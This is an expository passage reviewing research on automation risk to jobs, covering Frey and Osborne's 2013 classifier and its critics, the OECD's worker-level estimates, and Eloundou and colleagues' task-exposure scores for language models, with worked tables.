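To check the classifier, Frey and Osborne trained it on a random half of the 70 occupations, had it predict the labels of the other half, and repeated this 100 times. They measured its accuracy by the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen occupation labelled 1 higher than a randomly chosen occupation labelled 0. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. The Gaussian process classifier got 0.894, against 0.827 for ordinary logistic regression, in which a higher rating can only push the score steadily up or down.

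An AUC of 0.894 means the classifier agrees well with the labels. It doesn't measure whether the labels are right, or whether anyone later automated the occupations. If the group in Oxford had consistently overestimated what computers could do in offices, the classifier would have learned the same error and could still have had a high AUC. Frey and Osborne acknowledged that nobody can tell whether an occupation is automatable until someone automates it.

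For the final estimates, Frey and Osborne trained the classifier on all 70 labels and applied it to all 702 occupations, including the 70 labeled ones. Because they allowed for mistakes in the labels, some occupations received a probability that contradicted their label.

| Occupation | Label | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians and surgeons | 0 | 0.004 |
| Lawyers | 0 | 0.035 |
| Mathematicians | none | 0.047 |
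| Electricians | none | 0.15 |
| Surveyors | 1 | 0.38 |
| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | 0 | 0.69 |
| Heavy truck drivers | none | 0.79 |
| Retail salespersons | none | 0.92 |
| Waiters and waitresses | 0 | 0.94 |
| Accountants and auditors | 1 | 0.94 |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | 1 | 0.94 |

### The results

Frey and Osborne combined the probabilities with 2010 employment data covering about 138 million jobs, or 97 percent of the total. They estimated that 47 percent of employment was at high risk (a probability of at least 0.7), 19 percent at medium risk and 33 percent at low risk (below 0.3). The shares don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

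Most transportation, office and factory workers were in the high-risk group. Many sales and service workers were too, because jobs like cashier and telemarketer involve talking to customers but don't require much social intelligence. Management, education, health care, engineering and the arts were mostly at low risk. Low-risk occupations averaged 51 out of 100 for originality, and high-risk ones averaged 32.

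Occupations with higher probabilities of automation tended to pay less and to have fewer workers with a bachelor's degree. Frey and Osborne expected the next wave of automation to mainly affect low-paid workers, which would be a change from job polarization. In their view, these workers would need creative and social skills to move into safer jobs.

### Doubts about the labels

The probabilities for the 632 unlabelled occupations came from the labels on the other 70, so a few bad labels could affect many occupations. Coelli and Borland think accountants and auditors were mislabelled. O\*NET lists 17 tasks for the occupation, including interviewing workers, conferring with company officials about regulation, and designing record-keeping systems. It is hard to see how anyone in 2013 could have judged that equipment could do all of these.

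Coelli and Borland also object to the instruction to assume that the data exists, because collecting data is part of many jobs. Of the 13 nonroutine cognitive occupations labelled automatable, 12 had average or above-average ratings for getting information. Coelli and Borland suspect that machine-learning experts overestimate their own field, and point out that nobody explained how the group combined its members' opinions.

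*Automation and the future of work* (Osborne and Frey, 2018), an earlier defence of the study, says that the experts assessed each task using detailed descriptions. The 2013 paper describes the process more modestly, as "eyeballing" the tasks and job description. Osborne and Frey also argued that their classifier could correct the experts' mistakes. The experts had considered waiters safe from automation, but the classifier rated them as at risk, and in 2016 a restaurant chain called Eatsa opened without waiters.

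One restaurant chain is weak evidence about an occupation, since customers elsewhere may still want waiters. The exercise also cannot produce evidence against the method if agreement between the classifier and the labels, as shown by a high AUC, counts as support and disagreements count as corrections to the labels.

Some of the unlabelled occupations also got odd results. Brandes and Wattenhofer (2016), in *Opening the Frey/Osborne Black Box*, picked out compensation and benefits managers, whose probability of automation is 96 percent. The probability is 0.6 percent for human resources managers and 47 percent for compensation and benefits specialists. It seems unlikely that managing this work is so much easier to automate than doing it.

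The wording of the question matters too. *The Future of Employment Revisited* (2021) asked new experts whether technology would replace an occupation's characteristic tasks "to a significant degree within the next 10 years". Unlike the 2013 question, this one sets a deadline and doesn't require a machine to do everything.

### Dexterity and higher risk

Coelli and Borland found that occupations needing more manual dexterity tend to have higher final probabilities of automation, the opposite of what we would expect if dexterity were a bottleneck. Occupations with a probability of 1 would need about 1.1 points more manual dexterity on O\*NET's level scale than those with a probability of 0. Finger dexterity and cramped work spaces also go with higher risk. Among the 70 labelled occupations, none of the three has a clear relationship with automatability.

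Part of the explanation is that jobs requiring skilled hands often require little originality or persuasion. When Coelli and Borland controlled for the other ratings in a logistic regression on the 70 labels, manual dexterity and cramped spaces made a label of 1 less likely, as the theory implies, but finger dexterity and negotiation made it more likely. With nine overlapping ratings and only 70 occupations, none of these results is very reliable.

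The more serious objection is that a real bottleneck should protect a job by itself. A robot that can't keep its footing on an old roof can't replace a roofer, however little originality the job requires. Roofers nevertheless have a 0.90 probability of automation. Coelli and Borland doubt that the classifier is flexible enough to treat one missing ability as decisive, and Osborne and Frey don't discuss dexterity in their defence.

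### The threshold and the two waves

The 47 percent figure also depends on the probability of automation above which a job counts as high risk. Coelli and Borland recalculated the share of employment above different thresholds. At Frey and Osborne's threshold of 0.7, they got 48 percent instead of 47 because they used slightly different employment data.

| Threshold | Share of jobs at high risk |
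|---|---|
| 0.50 | 64% |
| 0.60 | 60% |
| 0.70 | 48% |
| 0.80 | 43% |
| 0.90 | 31% |
| 0.95 | 17% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.65 would have put 53 percent of jobs at high risk, because several large occupations score just below 0.7, including janitors (0.66), delivery drivers (0.69) and maids (0.69). Nothing about the technology makes 0.7 the right threshold, and Osborne and Frey didn't defend the choice in 2018. The ranking of occupations doesn't depend on the threshold, so it is safer to rely on than the 47 percent figure.

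Frey and Osborne found that most occupations had either a high or a low probability of automation, with fewer in between. They suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline with two waves. Computers would first take over the high-probability jobs, and progress would then slow until engineers overcame the creative and social bottlenecks.

Coelli and Borland think the two peaks are much more likely to be an artefact of the method. The labels were split almost evenly between 0 and 1, and a logistic function pushes scores toward those two ends. Osborne and Frey had earlier attributed the peaks to the classifier's confidence about most occupations, and argued that its success in predicting hidden labels supported this confidence.

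Their explanation doesn't support the timeline. The AUC depends only on how the classifier ranks occupations, so rescaling every probability to between 0.4 and 0.6 would remove the high and low peaks without changing the AUC. The occupations with hidden labels were also easy cases, because the group had labelled only occupations it felt sure about. Even a well-founded high probability that computers can do a job is little evidence of when they will.

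### What the 47 percent was meant to predict

In 2018, Osborne and Frey complained mainly that readers had taken their estimate for a forecast of mass unemployment. They wrote that it "wasn't even a prediction" and that it did not cover the pace of automation. The 2013 paper does include a disclaimer about actual automation, and it lists wages, regulation and public resistance among the factors they left out. But they also wrote that the high-risk jobs could be automated "perhaps over the next decade or two", which gave readers some reason to infer a rough date.

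Frey and Osborne also argued that 47 percent isn't extraordinary by historical standards. More than 40 percent of American workers were in agriculture in 1900, and fewer than 2 percent are now. The comparison is a fair reply to people who find the number absurd, though the move out of farming took most of a century.

By 2018, other economists had adapted the method to data on individual workers and estimated that 9 percent of jobs were at high risk in the United States and 14 percent across the OECD's mostly rich member countries. Osborne and Frey doubted that tasks vary enough from one truck driver to another to explain such a gap. They added that even if tasks do vary that much, firms tend to simplify work so that they can use a new machine, just as farms with different soils all ended up with tractors. They also objected that the 9 percent estimate took workers' sex, education and income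 into account, which would make a taxi driver with a doctorate safer from self-driving cars than one without. Finally, they argued that their classifier predicted hidden labels better than the OECD's model did, but this again measures agreement with the labels.

### Employment since 2010

If technology affects employment and Frey and Osborne ranked occupations accurately by risk, employment should have grown more slowly in the riskier ones. Coelli and Borland tested this with official data for 701 occupations, giving larger occupations more weight. From 2013 to 2018, employment grew by about 13.0 percent in an occupation with an automation probability of 0 and by 6.4 percent in one with a probability of 1, a gap of 6.59 percentage points.

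They then tested whether the probabilities added anything to existing measures of routine work, controlling for either the 2003 categories or Autor and Dorn's index of routine task intensity (RTI). They also repeated the test for 2010 to 2018, since Frey and Osborne's data described jobs in 2010. The table gives the gap in growth between jobs with a probability of 1 and jobs with a probability of 0, with the standard error in brackets. The margin of error is about twice the standard error.

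| Period | Probability alone | Allowing for routine categories | Allowing for RTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–18 | −6.59 (2.40) | −2.69 (2.85) | −1.59 (4.19) |
| 2010–18 | −7.05 (3.87) | +1.90 (4.73) | −0.63 (6.86) |

Occupations with higher automation probabilities did grow more slowly, especially after 2013, but the probabilities explained only about 2 percent of the variation in growth. Once Coelli and Borland controlled for routine work, the relationship was no longer statistically significant. Employment in routine cognitive occupations grew by only about 1 percent between 2013 and 2018, compared with 11 or 12 percent in the other three categories. The two measures overlap heavily, since 81 percent of routine cognitive jobs were in Frey and Osborne's high-risk group, compared with 12 percent of nonroutine cognitive jobs.

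Coelli and Borland conclude that the probabilities add nothing to predictions of employment, but the data are less decisive. The estimate of −2.69 has a margin of error of nearly six points, so it is compatible with no effect and with one as large as the original 6.59. The test also came early for the claims that most distinguish Frey and Osborne's study from the older approach. Those claims concern nonroutine work such as driving, and few employers could have replaced drivers by 2018.

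Employment depends on much more than whether a job can be automated. Frey and Osborne gave personal care aides a 0.74 probability of automation, yet the number of aides grew from 1.14 million in 2013 to over 2 million in 2018.

Two later comparisons extend the period, but neither is as careful. *Oops* (2022), from the think tank ITIF, compared Frey and Osborne's probabilities with employment changes from 2013 to 2021. Riskier occupations did slightly worse, with a correlation of 0.26, so the probabilities account for about 7 percent of the variation. Insurance underwriters, with one of the highest probabilities, grew by 16.4 percent, while recreational therapists, with the lowest, shrank by 8.9 percent. ITIF presents this as the failure of a forecast that 47 percent of jobs would disappear. Frey and Osborne never made that forecast, but the correlation is still useful.

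*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) found that from 2019 to 2024, employment fell by an average of 3 percent in high-risk occupations and 6 percent in medium-risk ones, and that both groups did worse than low-risk occupations. The study covered only 70 occupations, chosen because AI was either especially useful or especially useless for them, and weighted them equally regardless of size. The average for the 36 high-risk occupations is therefore sensitive to fashion models, whose employment rose by 131 percent. Without them, the average fall would be about 6 percent, the same as for medium-risk occupations. Employment of telemarketers and switchboard operators, both rated above 0.95, fell by about half, while employment of forklift drivers (0.93) rose by 28 percent.

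None of these studies controls for routine work over the whole period since 2013. The evidence so far suggests that Frey and Osborne's ranking is somewhat informative about which occupations grow slowly, mostly because it identifies routine office work.

### The reappraisal after generative AI

Ten years after their study, Frey and Osborne reconsidered the bottlenecks in *Jobs will be automated, but not because of the latest Generative AI*, this time in light of large language models. They accepted that there had been meaningful progress in creative and social tasks, but still expected the bottlenecks to hold for the foreseeable future unless there was a major breakthrough. They considered generative AI "not yet an automation technology" because a person had to prompt it and then select, check and edit the results.

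Frey and Osborne did revise the social bottleneck. Frey (2023) wrote in *Generative AI has potential to disrupt labour markets* that AI might replace people in many virtual settings, so a task that can be done remotely could potentially be automated too. In-person contact remained protected, particularly in long-standing relationships. Osborne thought mistakes would confine AI in the physical world to lower-stakes work such as warehousing. They also expected AI to help less skilled workers most, by bringing their writing up to an average standard, while creative professionals might face more competition and lower pay.

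Frey and Osborne changed their minds less about creativity. They argued that an AI can imitate Shakespeare because his works exist, but that someone who wants something entirely new can't say what the system should aim for. Frey told Fortune (2023) that the technology was suited to "sequels rather than breakthroughs".

Broady and colleagues argue that all three bottlenecks now limit automation less than they did in 2013. Some of their examples match difficulties that Frey and Osborne listed. Frey and Osborne had doubted that a computer could make a subtle joke, but in a 2024 experiment people rated ChatGPT's jokes as at least as funny as those written by people. The humanoid robot Atlas can now recover after dropping an object. In a 2025 study, several language models averaged 82 percent on tests of emotional intelligence, against 56 percent for people. These are demonstrations and test scores,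 though, and a high score on a written test doesn't mean that a model could calm an angry patient.

### Mathematicians and the creative bottleneck

Frey and Osborne's classifier estimated a low probability of automation for mathematicians, 0.047. They attributed the safety of science and engineering jobs largely to the creativity these jobs require, which they considered a bottleneck to automation. As an example, they cited O\*NET's description of mathematicians as people who develop new principles and extend mathematical knowledge.

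In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to many practical problems. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. That is a breakthrough by any ordinary standard. AI can now do some of the work that Frey and Osborne had considered out of reach for a decade or two, and that they still doubted it could do in 2023.

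The result better fits another part of their theory, that computers do well where people can state the criteria for success and easily check whether a solution meets them. A proof is either valid or not, and OpenAI's came with a version that a computer program could check. Fashion designers have no such test for a new dress. O\*NET's originality rating measures how much inventiveness a job requires, but not whether anyone can check the result, so the classifier could not distinguish these two kinds of creative work.

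Finding proofs is only one of mathematicians' tasks, so the proof doesn't settle what will happen to their jobs. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a solution to a decades-old problem about the cheapest way to connect a network. Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that they credited the main ideas to AI and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying them. Someone also has to decide which problems are worth solving.

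OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) gives more general reasons why an occupation can survive when AI can do many of its tasks. Customers may want to deal with a person, an institution may need someone to be accountable, or lower costs may increase demand enough to create more work. Any of these could apply to mathematicians. But a university or company might decide it needs fewer of them if each can produce far more results. The proofs are only weeks old, so employment figures can't yet show which effect is stronger.

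## Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016): a 9 percent estimate from workers' own reports

Frey and Osborne gave everyone in an occupation the same probability of automation. A bookkeeping clerk who spends all day alone with invoices counted the same as one who spends half the day talking to clients. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, argued that this overstates the risk, because machines take over tasks and many people in supposedly high-risk occupations also do tasks that are hard to automate. They instead estimated a risk for each worker and, using the same threshold of 0.7, found that 9 percent of American jobs were at high risk, compared with Frey and Osborne's 47 percent.

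Arntz and colleagues gave two examples from the survey that Autor and Handel had used. Frey and Osborne had estimated a 98 percent probability of automation for bookkeeping clerks, but only 24 percent of these clerks did their job without group work or face-to-face contact. The estimate for retail salespeople was 92 percent, but only 4 percent of them worked without either.

The clerks are the better example of how work differs among people with the same job title. Nearly all salespeople deal with other people, so their figure is weak evidence of such differences. It points to a disagreement about whether dealing with customers protects a job, which Frey and Osborne doubted.

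### From occupations to workers

Arntz and colleagues based their estimates on the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC), which the OECD runs in many countries. It asks people how often they do tasks such as selling, advising others, reading manuals or working with their hands. A task that someone does every day counts as 1, and one they do less than once a month counts as 1/30.

The public data give only broad occupation groups, so Arntz and colleagues couldn't tell which of Frey and Osborne's 702 probabilities belonged to which worker. They dealt with this in four steps:

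1. They gave each American worker all the probabilities found in that worker's occupation group, with equal weight.
2. They fitted a model that predicts the probability from the worker's tasks, along with sex, education, test scores, income, industry and size of firm.
3. They compared each worker's prediction with the possible probabilities, gave more weight to the closest ones and fitted the model again. They repeated this until the weights settled.
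4. They applied the final model to workers in all 21 countries and counted those with a predicted risk of at least 70 percent.

Suppose a worker's group contains occupations with scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, and the model predicts 0.8 from the worker's answers. In the next round, the occupation at 0.9 gets more weight and the one at 0.2 gets less. The procedure estimates the worker's likely occupation from the answers, then uses that estimate to improve the model.

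The model is fractional, meaning it predicts a number between 0 and 1 rather than a yes or no. Predicted risk was lower in jobs that required more education, cooperation or influencing people, and higher in jobs that involved more selling, exchanging information or using fingers and hands. As in Frey and Osborne's results, manual work that was supposed to be a bottleneck to automation was associated with higher risk.

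### Differences between countries

The average across the 21 countries was also 9 percent, with country estimates ranging from 6 percent in Korea and Estonia to 12 percent in Austria and Germany. The model assumes that workers who give the same answers face the same risk in every country, so these differences come entirely from the workers' answers and characteristics.

The mix of industries and occupations explained little of the variation, while education explained more. Austrians did less automatable work than Americans with the same education, which lowered Austria's high-risk share by 2.2 percentage points relative to America's. But Austria had more workers with low or medium qualifications, which raised its share by 5.5 points. Countries that invested heavily in information technology tended to have lower risk, perhaps because their firms had already automated the easiest tasks.

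Arntz and colleagues didn't expect 9 percent of jobs to disappear, partly because firms can be slow to adopt a technology. They cited a survey in which only 4 percent of German firms had started or were about to start projects to connect their production digitally.

### Nedelkoska and Quintini: 14 percent in 32 countries

Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018), in *Automation, skills use and training*, extended the estimates to 32 countries. They used finer occupation codes and chose survey questions that matched Frey and Osborne's bottlenecks more closely. They fitted their model to Canadian data on the occupations that Frey and Osborne had labeled by hand, then applied it to the other countries. They chose Canada because its data had detailed occupation codes and the largest sample.

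They found that 14 percent of jobs, equivalent to more than 66 million workers, had a risk above 70 percent. The share ranged from about 6 percent in Norway to about a third in Slovakia, and was 10 percent in the United States. Temizel's (2020) master's thesis, *Who is at risk of automation?*, repeated the method and also got about 14 percent overall and 10 percent for the United States. The thesis used the same survey, so it checks the calculation more than the assumptions.

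A further 32 percent of jobs had a risk between 50 and 70 percent. This risk is the estimated chance that machines could do the whole job, not the share of its tasks they could do. IZA World of Labor (2018), summarizing the study, took the figure to mean that machines could do a significant share of the tasks in these jobs and change the skills the jobs require. That may well be true, but it doesn't follow from the estimated risk.

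### How averaging lowers the estimate

A model that can't distinguish between occupations gives them similar predictions, near their average. The example below shows how this can change the high-risk share, using four invented occupations in one broad group. The 100 workers in each occupation all do the same work.

| Occupation | Probability for the occupation | Prediction from the group average |
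|---|---|---|
| Invoice clerk | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Payroll clerk | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Dispatcher | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Complaints clerk | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| **Share of workers at 0.7 or above** | **50%** | **0%** |

The average risk is 0.62 in both columns, but the high-risk share falls from half to zero. Workers in the same occupation don't differ here, so differences among them can't explain the fall. If a survey question separated the first two occupations from the other two, the predictions would be 0.925 and 0.315, and half the workers would be at high risk again.

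Averaging can also raise the count, because every worker in a group with an average of 0.75 would count as high risk, including those whose own risk is below 0.7. But the high-risk share usually falls when predictions move toward a middle value well below 0.7.

Coelli and Borland think something like this explains most of the gap between 47 and 9 percent. The survey data Arntz and colleagues used have only 39 occupation groups, each covering an average of 18 of Frey and Osborne's occupations. Everyone surveyed also answers the same questions, which may fail to distinguish routine jobs from nonroutine manual ones. Coelli and Borland conclude that variation among workers in the same occupation doesn't seem to be the cause. But they base this on their own unpublished paper, so the claim is hard to check.

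Nedelkoska and Quintini's results partly test Coelli and Borland's explanation. If the broad groups were the main problem, finer codes should have brought the American estimate much closer to 47 percent, but the estimate was only 10 percent. The survey questions are therefore the more likely part of the explanation, though the questions in PIAAC can't be the only ones at fault. A study that combined a different European survey with Frey and Osborne's probabilities put 14 percent of EU workers at high risk.

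### Measuring the effect of tasks and models

Arntz and colleagues attribute their low figure mainly to variation within occupations. In *Revisiting the Risk of Automation*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2017) calculated that accounting for this variation lowers the high-risk share of American jobs from 38 to 9 percent, with everything else held the same.

*The Future of Employment Revisited* found a smaller effect in Austria. The researchers combined 35 experts' yes/no answers about common occupations with the PIAAC survey. They fitted their models to German workers, whose data had detailed occupation codes, and then applied the models to Austrian workers.

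| What the model was fitted to | Tasks used | Austrian jobs at high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no labels | Each worker's own | 45% |
| Share of experts who said yes | Median for the occupation | 20% |
| Share of experts who said yes | Each worker's own | 12% |

Using each worker's own tasks lowered the estimated share by 8 points, from 20 to 12 percent. Switching from yes/no labels to the share of experts who said yes lowered it by 33 points, from 45 to 12 percent. Both models use the same logistic function, so this difference comes from the outcome being predicted.

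For the yes/no version, the researchers kept only the 45 occupations on which at least three quarters of the experts agreed. They labeled bookkeeping clerks a yes, since 93 percent of the experts said yes, and dropped secretaries, for whom only 61 percent did. A model trained only on clear cases tends to produce confident predictions. The fractional version kept secretaries at 0.61, and its predictions bunched in the middle. When the researchers lowered the required agreement to 50 percent, the yes/no results moved toward the fractional ones.

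The researchers consider the lower shares more plausible because the fractional model's predictions had a correlation of 0.68 with data not used to fit it, compared with slightly above 0.6 for the yes/no model. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the two models were predicting different things. Both models ranked broad occupation groups in much the same order, with clerical workers at the top.

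The Austrian experiment doesn't fully explain Nedelkoska and Quintini's result, because they also started from yes/no labels and still found few high-risk jobs. A yes/no model can give mid-range predictions if the survey answers are only weakly related to the labels. Variation within occupations, the choice of model and the limits of the survey probably all contribute to the gap. No study has separated these three effects for the United States using the same data throughout.

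### Frey and Osborne's objections

Osborne and Frey's objection to using workers' personal characteristics in the 9 percent estimate is stronger for some characteristics than for others. Income could be informative if better-paid accountants do different work that the survey doesn't record, but it is hard to argue that a driver's sex affects whether a taxi can drive itself.

Nedelkoska and Quintini's estimate was higher than Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn's, and Osborne and Frey thought this might be because Nedelkoska and Quintini left out demographic variables. But for the United States, the two estimates differ by only one percentage point. Demographic variables therefore probably explain little of the gap between 9 and 47 percent, although other differences between the studies could hide some of the variables' effect.

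Osborne and Frey's other complaint was that Nedelkoska and Quintini's linear model was less accurate than their own classifier. Less accurate models tend to give less confident predictions, which may help explain why so few jobs passed 0.7. Osborne and Frey also asked the OECD to publish how risk varied among workers in each occupation, because it had offered no evidence that many truck drivers, for example, were safe.

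They also pointed out that the median job in Nedelkoska and Quintini's study had a 48 percent risk. Many jobs were therefore not far below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the OECD share would be 46 percent (14 plus 32), against 64 percent for Frey and Osborne in Coelli and Borland's recalculation. The gap would shrink from 33 points to 18, though the OECD figure covers 32 countries and the Frey and Osborne figure covers only the United States.

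All of these American estimates still depend on the judgments about 70 occupations that Frey and Osborne collected in 2013. *What skills and abilities can automation technologies replicate*, a later OECD study, collected new judgments by asking AI experts to rate about 100 skills and abilities instead of whole occupations. It then used O\*NET to work out which occupations needed them.

### What happened to employment

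In a brief on Nedelkoska and Quintini's study, the OECD (2018) reported that workers in high-risk occupations already had much higher unemployment, and saw this as a sign that automation was affecting them. But these workers also tend to have less education, which is associated with higher unemployment for other reasons. Following the same occupations over time is more informative.

The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) tracked employment in 38 broad occupations in 21 countries from 2012 to 2019. It split the occupations into two halves by Nedelkoska and Quintini's estimates of automation risk. Employment grew by an average of 6 percent in the riskier half and 18 percent in the safer half.

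The OECD called the estimates good predictors of employment growth. The difference is large, but there were exceptions. Food preparation assistants had the highest risk, with half of their jobs above the threshold, yet their employment grew faster than that of any other group except information technology professionals. Employment of sales workers fell, although their risk was slightly below average. The averages also give a small occupation like forestry the same weight as a large one like sales, and they don't adjust for how routine the work was.

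The comparison tests only the ranking of occupations. It can't show whether 9, 14 or 47 percent is the best estimate, because models that produce different estimates of the share of jobs at high risk can still rank occupations similarly.

Countries with higher estimated risk didn't have slower employment growth. Their productivity tended to grow faster, and the OECD suggested that automation may have lowered prices and increased demand enough to offset the jobs it replaced. But jobs became somewhat less stable in riskier occupations. For every 10 percentage points of extra risk, the time workers had spent with their employer, adjusted for age, fell by the equivalent of about a month over the seven years.

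In 2012, 74 percent of workers with little education were in the riskier half of occupations, compared with 13 percent of highly educated workers. By 2019, the less educated had become more concentrated in the riskiest jobs. Their employment rate still kept pace with that of other groups, largely because their share of the working-age population had fallen by an average of 4 percentage points.

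## Eloundou and co-authors (2023): scoring tasks for language models

The estimates of 47, 14 and 9 percent all rest on judgments that Frey, Osborne and their colleagues made in 2013 about 70 whole occupations. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) instead had people and a language model rate individual tasks. The raters decided whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes, a much easier standard to meet than doing a whole job. By this measure, about 80 percent of American workers were in occupations with at least 10 percent of their tasks exposed, and 19 percent were in occupations with at least half exposed.

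The title is a pun on GPT, which is both OpenAI's name for its language models and economists' abbreviation for a general-purpose technology, such as the steam engine. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI.

### Earlier scores for AI

Other researchers had scored occupations for AI before chatbots were common. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe three methods that are still in use.

Felten, Raj and Seamans started from applications of AI, such as image recognition and language modeling. Experts rated the progress of each application, and online crowd workers rated how closely it related to each ability in O\*NET, such as oral comprehension or arm-hand steadiness. An occupation scores high if it relies heavily on abilities closely related to applications that are progressing quickly.

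Webb found AI patents by searching for terms like "neural network", took verb-noun pairs from their titles, such as "diagnose" and "disease", and looked for the same pairs in O\*NET's task descriptions. This method relies on inventions instead of opinions, but it can miss a task that O\*NET describes in other words. Some results are hard to explain, such as astronomers and water treatment plant operators both getting the highest possible score.

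Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock wrote a rubric, or set of scoring instructions, for judging whether machine learning could do a task, and crowd workers applied it. Concierges and mechanical drafters received the highest scores. Eloundou and colleagues, who included Rock, built mainly on this method but wrote a new rubric for language models.

### The rubric

Raters imagine a worker of average expertise who has a laptop and OpenAI's most powerful language model. The model can take in up to 2,000 words of context and has no information from the past year unless the worker supplies it. The quality of the work must stay the same, meaning the person who receives it wouldn't notice or care that a model had helped.

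| Label | Meaning | Examples from the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | The model can't halve the time | Repairing products after an inspection |
| E1 | A chatbot alone can halve the time | Translating text; summarizing a medium-length document |
| E2 | A chatbot alone can't, but software built on the model could | Searching an organization's records; negotiating a contract; prescribing allergy medication |

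Tasks that need a system to read or create images had their own label, E3, but the researchers merged it with E2 in every analysis.

Two of the instructions strongly affect the results. Raters had to give an E0 to any task that requires a lot of human interaction, such as an in-person demonstration, so the low exposure of such work is partly an assumption. They could give an E2 even if the necessary software didn't exist, as long as it was "easy to imagine".

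The human raters were the researchers and contractors who had experience reviewing the output of OpenAI's models. They mostly labeled O\*NET's 2,087 detailed work activities, many of which apply to several occupations, and the researchers then converted these labels into task scores. GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, labeled all 19,265 tasks directly. The researchers had adjusted its instructions until its labels agreed better with a sample of their own, so its agreement with the human raters is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

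People and GPT-4 agreed on whether to label a task E1 for 81 percent of tasks. Each gave an E1 to only about 15 percent of tasks, so they would have agreed on about 75 percent by chance. The correlation between their answers was just 0.22. These figures imply that GPT-4 gave an E1 to only about a third of the tasks that people had labeled E1. Agreement was much better on whether a task had any exposure at all (E1 or E2), at 82 percent of tasks compared with about 50 percent expected by chance.

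### Three ways to add up the labels

Eloundou and colleagues turned the labels into three scores for each occupation, where E1 and E2 stand for the shares of its tasks with those labels:

α = E1

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

ζ = E1 + E2

Suppose an event planner has ten tasks. Three are E1, such as drafting invitations. Four are E2, such as searching records of past bookings. The other three are E0, such as setting up the room.

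| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| α | 3 / 10 | 0.30 |
| β | (3 + 0.5 × 4) / 10 | 0.50 |
| ζ | (3 + 4) / 10 | 0.70 |

The researchers treat α as a lower bound and ζ as an upper bound. They prefer β, which gives E2 tasks half credit because someone still has to invest in the software. In most calculations, they give O\*NET's supplemental tasks half the weight of core tasks. If the planner's three E1 tasks were supplemental, β would fall to (1.5 + 2) / 8.5, or 0.41.

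β is easy to misread. The event planner's score of 0.50 counts as half the job's tasks being exposed, although a chatbot alone could speed up only three of the ten. A job made up entirely of E2 tasks would also score 0.50. The 80 and 19 percent figures both use β, so the 19 percent isn't literally the share of workers who have half their tasks exposed. By the human raters' labels, 3 percent of workers have more than half their tasks exposed if only E1 counts, and up to 49 percent have half or more exposed if E2 counts in full.

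### Which occupations scored high

The average occupation had an α of 0.14 under both human and GPT-4 ratings. Its ζ was 0.46 under human ratings and 0.55 under GPT-4's, so most of the exposure depended on software built around the model. Human raters labeled every task E1 or E2 in 15 occupations, and GPT-4 did so in 86. Thirty-four occupations, including dishwashers, stonemasons and motorcycle mechanics, had no exposed tasks by any measure.

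Human raters gave their highest β scores to survey researchers, writers and translators. GPT-4 rated every task that mathematicians do as E1, although Frey and Osborne had put mathematicians' probability of automation at 0.047. Exposure and automation risk are different, but the contrast shows that the 2013 ranking is a poor guide to where language models are useful.

### Why exposure now rises with pay

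Frey and Osborne's probabilities were highest in low-paid occupations. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues matched several scores to the same list of occupations and calculated each score's correlation with the logarithm of median pay.

| Score | Correlation with pay |
|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | −0.56 |
| Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock | −0.07 |
| Webb | +0.27 |
| Eloundou and colleagues | +0.42 |
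| Felten, Raj and Seamans | +0.54 |

Webb and Felten's team each developed their methods before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the reversal didn't begin with chatbots. Office and administrative jobs score high in both Frey and Osborne's study and the one by Eloundou and colleagues. The two studies differ mainly on manual jobs and well-paid professional ones.

Part of the reason is that the studies considered different technologies. Frey and Osborne considered robots and self-driving vehicles as well as software, and their classifier gave many manual jobs a high probability of automation. A language model can't do physical work, so Eloundou and colleagues' raters gave most manual tasks an E0, and many of these tasks belong to low-paid jobs.

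The studies also made different assumptions about professional work. Frey and Osborne treated originality, persuasion and negotiation as bottlenecks to automation, so managers and lawyers scored as low-risk. Under the 2023 rubric, writing is usually E1 and negotiating a contract is E2. The 2023 study also set a lower bar for exposure. A lawyer who can draft contracts in half the time but still has to appear in court is exposed by that standard, but safe by the 2013 one.

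The credit for E2 also contributes a lot to the rise. O\*NET sorts occupations into five groups by how much preparation they need, and median income rises from about $30,000 in the first group to just over $80,000 in the last. Eloundou and colleagues calculated average exposure for each group.

| Preparation | Example | α, people | α, GPT-4 | β, people | β, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 months | Dishwashers | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
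| 3 to 12 months | Bank tellers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1 to 2 years | Electricians | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| 2 to 4 years | Graphic designers | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| 4 years or more | Lawyers | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

β rises by 0.31 from the second group to the fourth in both the human labels and GPT-4's. E1 tasks account for about half of that rise in the human labels but only a fifth in GPT-4's. A chatbot alone was about as useful to lawyers as to bank tellers, according to GPT-4's labels.

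Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, found something similar when they combined GPT-4's labels with estimates of how American workers divide their labor among tasks.

| Label | Share of labor | Share of pay |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | 43% | 34% |
| E1 | 15% | 15% |
| E2 | 42% | 51% |

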